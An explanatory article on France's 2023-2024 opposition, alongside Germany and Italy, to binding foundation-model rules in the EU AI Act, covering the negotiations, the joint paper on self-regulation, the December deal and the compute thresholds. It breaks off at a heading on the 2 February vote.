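# France's opposition to binding rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

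## The draft rules for foundation models and the breakdown of 10 November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In November 2023, with only weeks of negotiation left, France, Germany and Italy opposed draft rules that would have placed legal duties on developers of foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies can build many different applications on. The best-known at the time was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. France had a developer of its own, the Paris start-up Mistral AI. In 2022, French officials had chaired the governments' side of the talks and drafted that side's first proposed duties for general-purpose AI.

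The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and imposes transparency duties in some low-risk cases. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk, according to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The Act's design comes from product safety law, so most duties fall on the company that puts a finished AI system on the market, much as they would on the manufacturer of a machine. Foundation models fit this scheme badly because they have no fixed purpose, and a developer may not know that a customer's customer is using its model to screen job applicants.

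### How the EU negotiates and votes

The Commission proposes a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments sit, each adopt a position and then have to agree on one text. They negotiate in trilogues, which are closed meetings that the Commission also attends. Negotiators take decisions in political trilogues, which officials prepare in technical meetings. The Council presidency, which rotates every six months and which Spain held in late 2023, negotiates on behalf of all the member states. Before a political trilogue, Spain needed a mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which also approves the negotiated text before ministers do.

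A law like the AI Act passes the Council if at least 15 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. A blocking minority needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. In 2023 Germany had about 19% of the population, France about 15% and Italy about 13%, or roughly 47% together. That was well over the population threshold, but they were one government short. If only those three had voted no, the other 24 could have passed the law while representing only about 53% of the population. Any fourth state, even one as small as Malta, would have completed the blocking minority. Without Italy, France and Germany had about 34% and would have needed more population as well as more governments.

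No vote was due in November 2023, but the three most populous member states, Germany, France and Italy, could use their voting weight in the Council as a threat. Spain, which held the Council presidency, needed a negotiating mandate and had reason to avoid entering the final negotiation without their support.

### From no rules to Article 28b

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for foundation models. Stanford researchers coined the term only later that year, and Kutterer explains that the Commission's drafters mostly had in mind narrow models, which developers train for one task such as classifying images. Suppliers of "pre-trained models" appeared in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, but were expected only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies building on their work.

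The governments then changed their position twice in a year. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an Article 52a that left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone marketed or used it for a purpose the law covered. France took over in January 2022 and reversed this approach. Its text of June 2022 added a title on general-purpose AI systems and extended some of the high-risk duties to providers whose systems might end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency completed the text, which the law firm Taylor Wessing reads as applying all the high-risk duties to such systems. Kutterer instead emphasizes that the text left the details to a later Commission act, which spared the governments a clash over a question on which they increasingly disagreed. She also notes that a developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

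The Council adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022, so France voted for it. ChatGPT had come out days before.

Parliament was slower and could take ChatGPT into account. Article 28b of its position of 14 June 2023 set out duties for developers of all foundation models, regardless of use. According to Kutterer's summary, developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They had to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, also lists a duty to register the model in an EU database before release. Developers of generative models also had to include safeguards against illegal output, disclose that content was machine-generated, and publish a summary of the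 copyrighted material in the training data.

The Council's Article 4b covered systems that might serve a high-risk use, while Parliament's Article 28b covered the model itself, before anyone had built it into a product. The Spanish presidency described this difference to the ambassadors in a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and judged that both articles responded to the same concerns.

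### The apparent consensus of October

The compromise between them was a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Spanish presidency outlined it in a Council of the European Union note of 17 October 2023. Developers of "very capable" models would submit them to regular "red-teaming", in which vetted outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They would also run a system for assessing and reducing risks, and accept compliance checks by independent auditors once the model was on the market.

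The presidency proposed to identify very capable models by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It wanted a threshold that matched the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025. A developer whose model was above the threshold could argue that it should not count as very capable, and a new AI Office inside the Commission could in exceptional cases add a model from below the threshold. The presidency had consulted the other governments between 4 and 12 October, and it wrote that it had addressed "all concerns expressed by the delegations".

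Negotiators discussed the plan at a political trilogue on 24 October, and accounts differ on how close they came to agreement. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) that they had developed general guidance on the strongest models. Taylor Wessing saw an agreement on tiers "on the cards", with Parliament giving up its plan to hold all foundation models to the same rules. In the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November 2023, however, the presidency recorded that the negotiators had explored "potential landing zones" for foundation models but had reached no agreement on them. At the end of October, the negotiators shared a direction, but no government had formally endorsed it.

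### The Spanish draft of 5 November

Spain turned that direction into legal text on 5 November. By Taylor Wessing's summary, every developer of a foundation model owed two things:

- technical documentation on what the model can do and where its limits lie;
- proof that it complied with copyright law.

Developers of "high-impact" models, the new name for the very capable ones, owed these in addition:

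- an entry for the model in the EU's public database;
- an assessment of the model's systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society or market;
- audits, for which, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models, Spain wanted independent third parties to have access to the model.

A separate rule covered general-purpose AI systems, the products built on such models. If a company licensed a system and put it to high-risk use, the provider had to name the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply. The Agence Europe reporter Mangin noted in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that Spain also proposed to abolish the exemptions for open-source models.

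Spain's draft enforcement chapter followed on 7 November. The law firm Akin, in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), reported that the Commission alone would investigate and enforce the duties on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could demand access to a model, order a developer to comply, and impose sanctions. High-impact models would also face red-teaming by the developer's own staff or by qualified outsiders. Digital Watch, in *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*, reported that a scientific panel would advise on which models counted as high-impact and that Spain had left the size of the penalties open. The draft would have shifted power from national governments to the Commission, since national authorities were to enforce the rest of the Act.

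Mistral would probably have fallen in the lower tier. Its one public model, Mistral 7B, had about 7.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Mistral did not publish its token count, but even a generous guess of ten trillion gives 6 × 7.3 billion × 10 trillion, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The presidency's note of 28 November set the threshold for the top tier at 10²⁶, more than two hundred times higher. On these numbers, the company would have had to provide documentation and a copyright policy but would not have faced audits.

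Mistral could not be certain of staying in the lower tier. The 5 November draft set no numerical threshold for "high-impact" models and required the Commission to define the term within 18 months of the law taking effect. Mistral planned to have much larger models by then. Because its existing model was free to download, ending the open-source exemptions would also have removed its most obvious way to avoid the lower tier's rules.

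### 8 to 10 November

On Wednesday 8 November Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, circulated their reply to the Spanish draft among colleagues. They wanted the law itself to contain the criteria for high-impact models. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the main criteria were the amount of training data, the number of parameters, the computing resources and the scores on performance benchmarks. The Commission would work out how to measure them and adjust the thresholds as the technology changed. Parliament and Spain thus agreed that there should be a line between the tiers, but disagreed about who should draw it and when.

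The next morning the Council's working party on telecommunications met in Brussels. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023) lists the AI Act as item four, a "preparatory discussion ahead of the trilogue", immediately after a debriefing on the AI safety summit that Britain had hosted at Bletchley Park the week before. Taylor Wessing reported that during this item government representatives opposed any plans to regulate foundation models, and that France, Germany and Italy were the most influential of them. Mangin described a narrower objection, that the law should regulate AI systems according to their risk and not regulate the models themselves. In practice the two objections are similar, because a law that covers only systems cannot include a tier of models. The objectors also called the tiers a "regulation within regulation" that would hold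 back European developers.

The date of the objections is better established than the list of countries that made them. The Council's papers confirm that Spain began consulting the governments on 9 November but do not name the ones that objected. Mangin named France and Germany among "several Member States", and the IAPP named only those two. Taylor Wessing and DLA Piper also listed Italy. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), an update of the Taylor Wessing article, named Germany and France "supported by Italy", which fits all the accounts best.

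On Friday 10 November, officials from Parliament and the Council met to work on these provisions. Parliament's representatives now received the governments' objections as a request to withdraw the tiered approach. The German news service Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2023) that Parliament's representatives left the room together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. They reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Taylor Wessing placed the walkout at the previous day's working party, which cannot be right, since that was a meeting of governments. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP how "we in Parliament left the room" and dated the walkout to that Friday.

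The meeting on 10 November was a technical meeting, although many accounts say that the trilogue collapsed that day. Agence Europe had listed it as a technical meeting in advance in *AI Act, European Parliament and Council negotiators hold more technical meetings* (2023), and the presidency's chronology shows only technical meetings and informal contacts between the political trilogues of 24 October and 6 December. The officials present had no power to end or settle the negotiation. Parliament's team left because the Council's negotiators could no longer say what they were offering, not because it had rejected an offer.

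The Spanish draft would have given the Commission exclusive powers, but neither Taylor Wessing nor the IAPP records the Commission intervening on 9 or 10 November. Its first known move was to circulate a compromise text on 19 November.

### Why the whole law was at risk

The dispute over one chapter could have stopped the whole Act from passing because little time was left to work around it. The last political trilogue of the year was on 6 December. Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January, and the European elections were in June 2024. Parliament's final session before the elections was in late April, and lawyers and translators needed weeks to prepare any agreed text for a vote. Kohn and van Neerven therefore put the deadline for a deal at around February. TIME reported that missing it could delay the law until early 2025, when a new Parliament and Commission would be in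 place.

The negotiators also could not drop the chapter on foundation models and pass the rest of the act. Foundation models were one of three open disputes, along with police use of facial recognition and the division of enforcement between the EU and its member states. Tudorache called the three "interlinked" and wanted to solve them in parallel, so that negotiators could trade a concession on one for a gain on another. "We look at the sixth of December as the last date," he said.

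Zenner told the IAPP that on Friday 10 November he would have put the law's chances of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he again put them at 50%. Spain had by then started mediating directly with the objecting governments to find a text that Parliament could also accept.

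## France's reasons and the joint paper with Germany and Italy

While Spain looked for a text that everyone could accept, France argued its case in public. On Friday 17 November 2023, President Emmanuel Macron sent a video message to the launch of Kyutai, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris. According to the Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023), he wanted the AI Act to "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" and asked for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive". The next day, the governments of Italy, France and Germany made that view their negotiating position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

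France's economy and finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, and its digital affairs minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had already made similar arguments. They did so before Spain's draft of 5 November, so they were criticising Parliament's text or regulation in general, not the tiered approach.

### The arguments and the replies

The French case centred on Macron's distinction between uses and technologies. The three governments wrote in the joint paper that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. A model that writes text may do no harm in an advertising agency but serious harm in a recruitment office, and the Act already covered recruitment. Barrot, answering the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac in the National Assembly, had described the law as one that classifies uses. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to the programming language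 C, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), answered in *Le Monde* on 27 November with *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*. They objected that rules for uses alone put nearly the whole burden on companies that build products on someone else's model, which would have to answer for faults they had not caused. A software firm that rents GPT-4 over the internet sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If the model ranks women below men, the firm cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. With a downloadable model such as Mistral 7B, it could retrain the model but still could not see the original data. The signatories added that even the designers of foundation models do not know exactly how these models work. This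 weakens Mensch's comparison with C, since C has a published specification and programmers can read and correct the code they write in it.

France also worried about the cost of compliance. An audit or a technical file takes about as much work for a developer with twenty employees as for one with several thousand, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's money and staff. In mid-2023 Barrot called Parliament's text "excessive" and warned that it could keep European companies from developing systems like ChatGPT, as AI Business' *France* reported. The joint paper contains a general complaint about administrative burdens but no estimate of what any proposed duty would cost.

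The tiered approach already reserved its expensive duties for the most powerful models, whose likely developers were mainly American. The three governments did not want that distinction either. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which draws on Reuters, reported their concern that customers would trust smaller European developers less if a code bound only large developers. That concern is hard to reconcile with the argument about cost, because it implies that binding rules can win a developer customers as well as cost it money. Bengio and colleagues drew that conclusion and called compliance a "label de confiance", a mark of trust, that would help European developers at home and abroad.

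The researcher Jascha Bareis argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that the proposal shifted the costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies rather than removing them.

The three governments objected to "un-tested norms" because foundation models were changing fast and the EU takes years to amend a law. They wrote that technical standards have more "adaptive capacity". Parliament's negotiators had already offered criteria that officials could update. One of them, Benifei, also floated taking the rules out of the law and leaving them to later implementing acts, though he told Agence Europe on 15 November that this was "not the desired scenario" (*Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). The G7 code of conduct that the three governments wanted to build on was hardly better tested, since it was only nineteen days old.

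Le Maire and Barrot's larger concern was that Europe should have its own AI developers. In April 2023 Barrot said it was indispensable for France and Europe to have their own models, according to Wavestone's *Souveraineté numérique* (2023). He later told the Assemblée nationale that the country had an "ardente obligation", a pressing duty, to see generative models developed in France and Europe within months. Le Maire spoke on the subject at a conference of the public investment bank Bpifrance on 5 October. Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Calls for Increased Tech Innovation Investment* (2023) quotes him as wanting to "first think about innovating, investing and developing", so that Europe would not be "overtaken a second time by American or Chinese technologies". In February 2024, after the dispute, he spoke at the opening of a Google AI centre in Paris and agreed with the region's president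 that Europe's habit was "de réguler avant d'innover", to regulate before innovating (Le Maire, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA*, 2024).

Few opponents disputed the goal, but they doubted that an exemption would serve it. On 15 November the German opposition politician Reinhard Brandl told the Bundestag's digital committee that 73% of the large models were in the United States and 15% came from China. Brandl took this as a reason to make things easier for European developers. Given those figures, however, an exemption for all foundation models would mostly have benefited American ones. Bengio and colleagues warned that an exemption would make European industry dependent on the most powerful suppliers and let those suppliers escape responsibility.

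The three governments also argued that a special tier for models, based on size or computing power, did not belong in a law that sorts uses by risk. A small model used to screen job applicants, for example, can do more harm than a large one used to write poems. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the joint paper and objected that a model's size does not measure its risk.

Supporters of the tiers worried instead about risks that begin with the model. Bareis pointed out that many products rest on a single model, so a bias or security flaw in it spreads to all of them. Bengio and colleagues also feared a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, which would not come from any one product. Computing power is only a rough guide to such dangers, and the October 2023 plan allowed for this by letting developers contest their classification. Bitkom had a good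 case against using size as the only criterion, but not against the idea that such risks exist.

### The joint paper clause by clause

The joint paper is about two pages long. The three governments begin by welcoming the AI Act and thanking the Spanish presidency for its efforts. They then distinguish between foundation models and general-purpose AI systems and accept legal rules only for the systems, which would mean that the law covers ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

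France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow two voluntary precedents. Article 69 of the draft Act encouraged suppliers of lower-risk systems to follow codes of conduct, and the G7 had agreed on a code through the "Hiroshima process", which its leaders started in May 2023. In ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the G7 code as voluntary and called on developers to sign it.

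The mandatory part is the model card, a public fact sheet that a developer would have to provide for each foundation model. It should explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The three governments give examples from current industry practice:

- the number of parameters;
- the intended use and possible limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming for security.

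The list does not include training data or copyright, although Spain's draft had covered copyright.

An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish any suspected violation. The three governments do not say who would sit on this body or whether it could demand documents or access to a model.

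France, Germany and Italy wrote that "no sanctions would be applied initially". After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches. An analysis and an impact assessment would also have to come first.

### Would it have bound anyone?

If a developer had released a model without a model card, a competitor could have reported it and the governance body could have published the suspicion. If the developer ignored the publicity, nothing more would have happened. Sanctions would have required further breaches, the end of the observation period, an impact assessment and probably a new EU law, which would normally have applied only to later breaches. A developer that published its card but tested its model badly might never have faced sanctions,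 because the clause covers only transparency.

Developers would also have had a large say in what the card contained. In the joint paper, the three governments asked for "some level of transparency and security" based on "best practices within the developers community". They gave the number of parameters as an example of what the card could include. Disclosing that number might still have hurt an American company, OpenAI, which had refused to reveal it for GPT-4, while Mistral published its own. But the three governments never made it a fixed requirement.

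It is also unclear whether every developer would have had to take part. The joint paper applies the duty to "each foundation model", but The Decoder described voluntary rules that would bind companies once they signed up. Rinke (2023), reporting for Reuters, wrote of "binding voluntary commitments" for large and small providers. If a company could decline to sign, the scheme would have been no stricter than the G7 code.

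Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He overstated his case by writing that the proposal had no external check, since the governance body could examine model cards and publicise suspected breaches. Bad publicity hurts a company that sells to banks or governments. Even on the most generous reading, though, mandatory self-regulation meant a duty to publish model cards, with public criticism as the only penalty for years.

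### Why Germany and Italy joined

The three governments had begun to align before Spain wrote its draft. On 30 October 2023 Le Maire met Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, and Italy's enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, in Rome, along with industry representatives from the three countries. In their joint press release, which appears in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the ministers committed to "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The joint paper repeats this wording, including the capital C, so its drafters evidently worked from the Rome text.

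In Rome, Habeck asked for innovation-friendly rules, "including general purpose AI", and for rules "where specific risks arise in application". But the ministers did not reject duties for foundation models or mention codes of conduct there. Le Maire even said the coming European law would help contain the risks. The press release therefore shows a shared direction, but not yet the position of 18 November.

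Germany had a model developer of its own to protect. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, called the German government the "enthusiastic champion" of Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up with funding from SAP and Bosch. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at its retreat in Meseberg. The company secured this access with very little lobbying staff. In the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), it declared spending of €30,001 to €40,000 on lobbying in 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time employees.

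The German group LobbyControl also obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI models rather than the models themselves. The German government then took that position. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the lobbying worked, which is plausible, but others were also pressing for lighter regulation. In June, European companies had warned in an open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, especially in generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 150 signatories. Brandl's Christian Democrats, the largest opposition party, were also urging the government to be less strict with European models. The meetings prove access, but they cannot establish whose arguments changed the government's mind.

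Italy's motives are harder to trace, and no Italian model developer has a comparable role in accounts of the dispute. Urso spoke in Rome of working "hand-in-hand with industry" and of Italy's plans for its G7 presidency in 2024. Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* summed up the ministers' programme as simpler rules, support for small companies, and investment. These aims fit a general industrial policy better than a dispute over one chapter of the AI Act.

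Germany was also less opposed to regulation than the joint paper suggests. Three days before the paper, Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for start-ups, explained the government's aims to the digital committee. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she wanted the law to treat the development of models separately from their use, as France did. But she also wanted regulation of development that would secure transparency and basic information, and she noted that Parliament had proposed similar things. Wissing was blunter, telling Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide". By 1 December, according to Table.Media, France still opposed tough rules but other countries were "somewhat more flexible", even though Germany and Italy had backed the joint paper.

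### Opponents and the deadlock of 27 November

Parliament rejected the joint paper at once. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quoted an anonymous parliamentary official who called it "a declaration of war". Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who worked on the law, said publicly that Parliament could not accept it. He said even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information sharing, the things Parliament wanted in the Act. Some other governments also wanted rules for foundation models, according to Meyer, who did not name them.

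A letter from researchers, think tanks and civil society groups backed Spain's tiered approach. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) presents this approach as a balanced version of Parliament's position. On 27 November, Amnesty International urged the three governments to stop delaying the law. The next day, AI experts warned the German government in another letter that an Act without foundation models would count as "a historic failure".

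Writers and artists objected that the joint paper left out copyright. In Germany, the Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network representing 16,500 authors and translators, expressed dismay at the government's new stance in a letter to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*. About 80 French cultural organisations sent a similar protest to the French government.

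Business groups did not all support the three governments' position either. Six technology and industry groups, including BSA and CCIA, asked for "co-regulation" that took account of international forums. DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, wanted a middle course. Many of its members would use AI models without building any, and it said the G7 code should not replace transparency duties for foundation models.

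Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was an awkward critic for France because he was a former French finance minister and was responsible for the AI Act in the Commission. In June, Breton (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need. In late November he told an audience of start-ups and investors in Marseille that Mistral was lobbying for its own business, not the public interest, according to HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), an IT company's retelling of press reports. He contrasted Mistral with Kyutai, the laboratory whose launch Macron had addressed. Breton has continued to defend regulation. Testifying under oath in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton* (2026), he said there was "pas d'innovation sans confiance" (no innovation without trust), though he was then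 defending EU digital law as a whole.

The Commission's compromise text of 19 November dropped the term "foundation model" and required the makers of particularly powerful general-purpose AI models to document them and accept official monitoring. Spain developed this into its own version, which, according to Brussels Signal, kept strict rules for models that crossed a threshold for either users or training data.

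Parliament and the Council still had no agreement when their officials met again on 27 November. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's side offered to accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic duties. Developers would have to give companies using their models the technical information needed to comply with the Act. Models that posed systemic risks would face binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact, and the new AI Office could evaluate them. Parliament was also willing to exempt models used in basic research.

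The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Spain had proposed audits for the most powerful models three weeks earlier, but was now defending the central demand of the joint paper. The meeting ended without progress. The member states' ambassadors were to discuss a revised mandate on 1 December, five days before the final trilogue.

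## The December 2023 agreement, France's last objections and the rules in practice

The last political trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023. When the negotiators broke off on Thursday morning, after 22 hours, they had provisional terms for foundation models but were still arguing about police use of AI, as IAPP (2023) reported. A document that Reuters saw already provided for a Commission list of models that pose a "systemic risk" and for public summaries of the content used in training, both of which are in the final law. The talks resumed on Friday 8 December and ended late that night with a deal on the whole Act.

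The meetings were closed, and press accounts do not show which government conceded what. But the Council's position clearly moved. On 27 November Spain refused to go beyond codes of conduct, and ten days later it accepted binding duties. The result resembles the offer Parliament's side made at the November meeting, except that Parliament's demand on environmental impact was reduced to an item on energy consumption in the technical documentation.

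Early reports made the deal look closer to the French position than it was. Deutsch (2023) wrote in the Bloomberg article *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* that developers of models with systemic risk would sign a "voluntary code of conduct". In the final Act, only the code is voluntary, and the underlying duties bind every such developer.

### The final rules

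The Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models, or GPAI models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the law, sets out four main duties for every developer:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties;
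- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if anyone may use, modify and distribute the model and its weights (the trained parameters) and architecture are public. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemption does not cover models the developer monetises. It also ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk.

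The Act counts only risks specific to the most capable models as systemic. Developers of such models have further duties under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

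Until the EU has a formal technical standard, a developer can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice. A developer that doesn't follow the code must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Codes thus have a permanent role in the law, though a smaller one than the three governments had wanted.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The fixed sum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €5 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of three times its annual sales. Such a penalty is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate, but the maximum is highest, relative to turnover, for the small developers that France said it wanted to protect.

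### The compute threshold

The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission's *Article 51* specifies. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token shows where that line falls:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.
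- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the final threshold of 10²⁵ at about 111 billion parameters. The Spanish presidency's note of 28 November had put the threshold at 10²⁶, which would have kept even the 405-billion-parameter model in the lower tier. The negotiators lowered the threshold tenfold within about ten days. This was a real loss for the French government, which worried about its own start-up growing into the upper tier.

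A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold. As in the Spanish plan of October, the Commission can apply the classification to a model below the threshold, and a developer can contest its model's classification. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The Commission later set a much lower guideline for what counts as a GPAI model at all: more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video. Mistral 7B would have reached that compute if trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens. A company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most start-ups that fine-tune a model use far less.

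### What France won and lost

The table compares the final Act with the three earlier texts.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All models** | Reduce foreseeable risks, document the rest, register the model | Technical documentation | Public model card under a code of conduct | Documentation for authorities and for companies using the model |
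| **Most powerful models** | Same rules as for all | Registration, risk assessment, audits | Same code as for all | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| **Copyright** | Summary of copyrighted training material, for generative models | Proof of compliance | Nothing | Compliance policy and summary of training content |
| **Outside checks** | Independent experts | Independent auditors, Commission investigations | Governance body could check model cards | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

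France, Germany and Italy had wanted the law to cover only AI systems, but France lost that argument. The law also covers models, with a separate tier for the most powerful ones and fines for violations. All model providers also have copyright obligations, a subject the three governments' joint paper had left out.

France did better on the content of the duties. Parliament had wanted every developer to identify and reduce risks, but the Act requires this only of those in the upper tier. The Act also left out the independent audits in the Spanish draft and Spain's proposal to abolish the open-source exemptions. Developers got an initial period without fines, as the joint paper had proposed, but it had a fixed end. The duties applied from August 2025 and the fines from August 2026.

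France's opposition did not bring about all of these changes. Parliament had accepted the idea of tiers, with lighter duties for smaller models, in October, before the three governments objected. The removal of the audits is easier to connect with their objections in November, because Spain was still proposing audits on 5 November.

### Macron in Toulouse

Macron criticised the deal at an innovation event in Toulouse on Monday 11 December, three days after it was reached. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* presented his remarks as a rejection of EU plans to regulate AI. In the longer quotation in the Slovenian technology magazine Računalniške novice, his objection was narrower. He said it was "never a good idea" to regulate faster and more strictly than Europe's main competitors, and so to regulate things that Europe would "no longer produce or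 invent".

He was particularly worried that the EU would have the world's toughest rules for foundation models, and he pointed out that Britain would not have the same restrictions. He cited Mistral, then eight months old, as an example of French genius. He said Europe would have to look at the rules again if it lost leaders or pioneers because of the law.

The speech mattered because the deal was still provisional. Officials had to turn it into a full legal text, which the governments and Parliament then had to approve.

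### The objections of January 2024

The new Belgian presidency presented the final text to the governments in the second half of January. In *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, Mangin described France as leading a group of countries still trying to change the text. Several delegations asked about open source, exemptions and when the rules would apply. France and Germany reportedly also wanted to reopen the rules on general-purpose AI, and some governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office.

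France's other concern was how much developers would have to reveal about their training data. A detailed public summary could help authors find out whether a company had used their work, but it could also show competitors how the company had built its model. Mangin reported one idea that would allow payments to the cultural sector for training data without making them fully public. France's cultural sector had already protested against the joint paper, and it now had reason to object to its government's request for more secrecy about training data.

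EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) stated that France and Germany had spent weeks trying to form a blocking minority against the law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups and a critic of both governments, did not say how it knew. The two countries' reservations are better attested. IAPP listed France, Austria, Germany and Italy as the countries with doubts about the text.

Those four governments would have been enough to block the law. They met the minimum of four states and represented about 49% of the EU's population, above the required 35%. Without Germany, the other three represented about 30%. Adding Slovakia, which was asking for clearer definitions, would have brought the group back to four states but only to about 31% of the population. France could delay the law with Germany's help, but it had little chance of blocking it without Germany.

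Germany decided on Tuesday 30 January to support the Act. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced the decision after his party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections. His spokesman said that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. EDRi inferred from leaked documents that Germany may have hesitated because it disliked the model rules, although some German representatives had blamed the lack of a ban on biometric surveillance. If EDRi was right, Germany gave up its main objection in return for a concession unrelated to foundation models.

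### The vote of 2 February

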